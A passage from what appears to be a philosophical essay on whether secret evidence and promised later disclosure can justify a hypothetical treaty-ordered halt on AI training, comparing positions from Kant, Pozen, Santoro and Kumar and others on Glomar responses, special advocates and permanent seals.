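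The invented halt contains secrets of both kinds. The one-page summary mentions an evaluation, so everyone knows there must be a test record, but it doesn't mention intelligence. The halted company would spend ten years disputing the test without knowing that an intercept about a second developer had helped persuade the council to stop training everywhere.

The company could do more if the summary included one more sentence: "Some of the evidence came from a member state's intelligence service and will stay sealed until at least 2040." It still couldn't read the intercept, but it could ask for a reviewer who understands intelligence, question the motives of the states most likely to have supplied it, and argue for an earlier date. It would also notice if 2040 passed and the evidence stayed sealed. People can't appeal against the sealing of a document they have never heard of, and Pozen points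 out that lawsuits and freedom of information requests also depend on knowing that the document exists.

Announcing that sealed evidence exists matters morally as well as practically. If two agencies opened identical files on the same day in 2040, the public would then know the same amount about both. But if only one agency had announced ten years earlier that it was holding sealed evidence, only that agency would have given people a chance to object during those years.

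Shallow secrets may also be safer for the agency. Pozen expects deep secrets to produce more leaks, because an insider who objects has so few people to tell. He suggests this is why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about a secret American surveillance programme. An evaluator who can take doubts about the grid test to the reviewers has less reason to give a journalist a transcript containing a working attack.

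Sometimes, though, even the announcement does harm. If the agency mentions intelligence, the second developer may start looking for the leak. American agencies handle such cases with a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists. Santoro and Kumar consider this unjustified because it leaves people ignorant and unable to appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more tolerant. A government could openly adopt a policy of sometimes giving such answers, so the practice could pass Kant's test if the public had debated the permitted grounds and someone checked how officials used them.

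A treaty could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a sealed intelligence section in every halt file, even if some were empty. The agency would always announce the section and its opening date, so the second developer couldn't tell from the announcement whether intelligence had been used. Reviewers would know whether the section contained anything. Santoro and Kumar might still object that the halted company wouldn't know whether intelligence had counted against it. But the company would know whom to ask, and the reviewers could answer as soon as the source was safe.

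### What each position would require

Suppose the agency published its one-page summary, without the extra sentence about intelligence, and promised to open the file in 2040, except for material still too dangerous to release. The table shows what each position would require and whether the summary and promise would be enough.

| Position | Main condition | Would the summary and the promise be enough? |
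|---|---|---|
| Kant | The agency could openly state its principle for withholding evidence without defeating its own purpose. | Possibly, but passing the test would not prove the halt just. |
| Gutmann and Thompson | People can openly debate the need for secret evidence and the rules for sealing it. | Only if that debate took place and the rules were public. |
| Santoro and Kumar | The people affected can examine the grounds within a time limit set by law. | No, if part of the grounds has no opening date. |
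| Mokrosinska | The order stays within the agency's lawful powers, and people know that secret evidence exists. | Not for the intercept, which nobody outside knows about. |
| Gross | Officials admit any breach of the rules, and the public is free to refuse ratification. | Not if the agency alone chooses what to release. |
| Pozen | Outsiders know that something is missing, and roughly what, early enough to respond. | For the test, mostly; for the intercept, no. |

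No position in the table treats the 2040 date as sufficient by itself. Most of the conditions concern what the agency or its members do before the halt or on the day of the order. These are fairly easy to meet, since the agency needs no extra evidence to publish its rules or to admit that it holds intelligence.

### Who is the public when a halt binds many states?

A national government can at least identify its own citizens. But the hypothetical halt stops developers in every member state, affects their customers elsewhere, and protects people who depend on power grids, some of whom live in countries that never joined the treaty.

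Pozen thinks a government owes less information to foreigners than to its citizens, even when its secret actions affect the foreigners more. On that view, the intelligence service that read the second developer's messages would owe the developer very little. But the agency acts in the name of all its members and can't treat the citizens of any of them as foreigners. If it uses the intercept to stop the developer's work, it has a duty to explain itself to the developer, even though the service had no such duty. The agency could partly meet this duty by accepting intelligence only from states that agree to let the reviewers see it.

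Some countries would struggle to meet the condition of open debate before joining. An effective halt would almost certainly have to include China, where people can't freely campaign against their government's decision to sign a treaty. A strict reading of Gutmann and Thompson would make any halt that bound Chinese citizens unacceptable. This seems too strict, since those citizens would have no more say over the danger without a treaty. It would be more workable to require the agency to publish its rules in every member's main languages and apply them equally. Critics in freer countries could then examine rules that also protect people who can't criticise them safely. But this wouldn't amount to consent by the Chinese public, and the agency shouldn't call it consent.

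Ratification raises a different problem, because some governments gain from a halt. If the agency stopped the leading developer, countries with lagging developers might forgive any breach of the rules. A simple majority vote to ratify would then be poor evidence that the world had no reason to regret the halt. The treaty could require support from at least some of the countries whose developers lost most. But no single government should be able to block ratification, or a director who had saved thousands of lives might go to prison because one country resented its commercial losses.

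### Do losses that nobody can repay defeat the promise?

States can compensate a developer for idle chips and staff, but they can't revive a small company that closed during the halt or help a patient who died before a delayed AI system found a treatment. Nobody could even show that the treatment would have reached the patient in time without the halt.

Santoro and Kumar accept that learning the reasons for a restriction does not make up for lost freedom. Their example is Guantánamo Bay, where the United States still held 30 prisoners in July 2023, including three who faced no charges and had not been recommended for release. No explanation could give these men back their years. Santoro and Kumar argue that the prisoners should still have a hearing, because it protects the value of a person's freedom to direct their own life, both for the prisoners and for everyone else.

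This is a good reason to give people an explanation, but a weaker reason to accept a long delay. A prisoner wants a hearing mainly because it might end the imprisonment. An explanation in 2040 could not end a halt that expired in 2030. The reviewers' report in June 2030 is closest to a prisoner's hearing, because it comes while the developer is still losing time. The later disclosures let other people check the reviewers' work, which is valuable but helps the developer much less.

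Requiring officials to always give their reasons before they impose an irreparable loss would rule out many emergency measures. A quarantine, for example, can make someone miss a parent's death, and doctors may have to order it before they can explain the evidence properly. Failing to order a halt could also cause irreparable losses, if the grid attack were real and hospitals lost power. Because such losses are possible either way, they don't settle whether secret evidence is ever acceptable. They do make a fast review more important, especially if the council wants to renew the halt, since each renewal adds to the losses and the agency has had longer to prepare its explanation.

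### What if some evidence can never be opened?

Grid operators will eventually repair their software, but a method for making a dangerous virus might have no good defence for as long as anyone can foresee. Santoro and Kumar allow exceptions to change only when people learn the grounds of a decision. Sealing the evidence permanently appears to break that condition.

A promise of later disclosure may not make present secrecy acceptable if the agency can separate the grounds for a halt from dangerous instructions. The agency could tell a developer that its model had designed a virus, how many attempts the model needed, that independent biologists thought the design would work, and what doubts the reviewers raised. None of this would tell anyone how to make the virus. However, the developer could not check the biologists' opinion.

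Someone else could check the secret evidence on the developer's behalf. In some British court cases, a government law officer such as the Attorney General appoints a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to challenge secret evidence for a person who isn't allowed to see it. The agency could similarly let a halted developer choose one reviewer from a list of cleared experts. The British arrangement has a serious drawback, because the advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the person after reading it, and so may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give. This problem should be smaller for a halt, since some of the developer's engineers know the model well and could get clearance to see the test.

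Other positions vary in how well they accommodate permanent secrets. Kant's test permits them, because a government could openly announce that it will never publish instructions for mass killing. Gutmann and Thompson could accept them if the public had debated the rule against publishing. Gross's proposal works badly, since the public can't make an informed decision to ratify an act when the decisive evidence will stay hidden. At most, the public could ratify the reviewers' conclusion.

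Officials might also be tempted to abuse a permanent seal by claiming that an embarrassing test contained a method with no defence. The agency should therefore have to justify this claim to outside experts for each document, and publish the number of documents it has permanently sealed. People would then have good reason to ask for an explanation if the number rose sharply from one halt to the next.

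If the agency already knew in 2030 that some evidence could never safely be released, promising to open the whole file in 2040 would be a lie that helped it win support for the halt. It could truthfully promise to open everything else, and to let an outside panel reconsider the remaining documents every five years.
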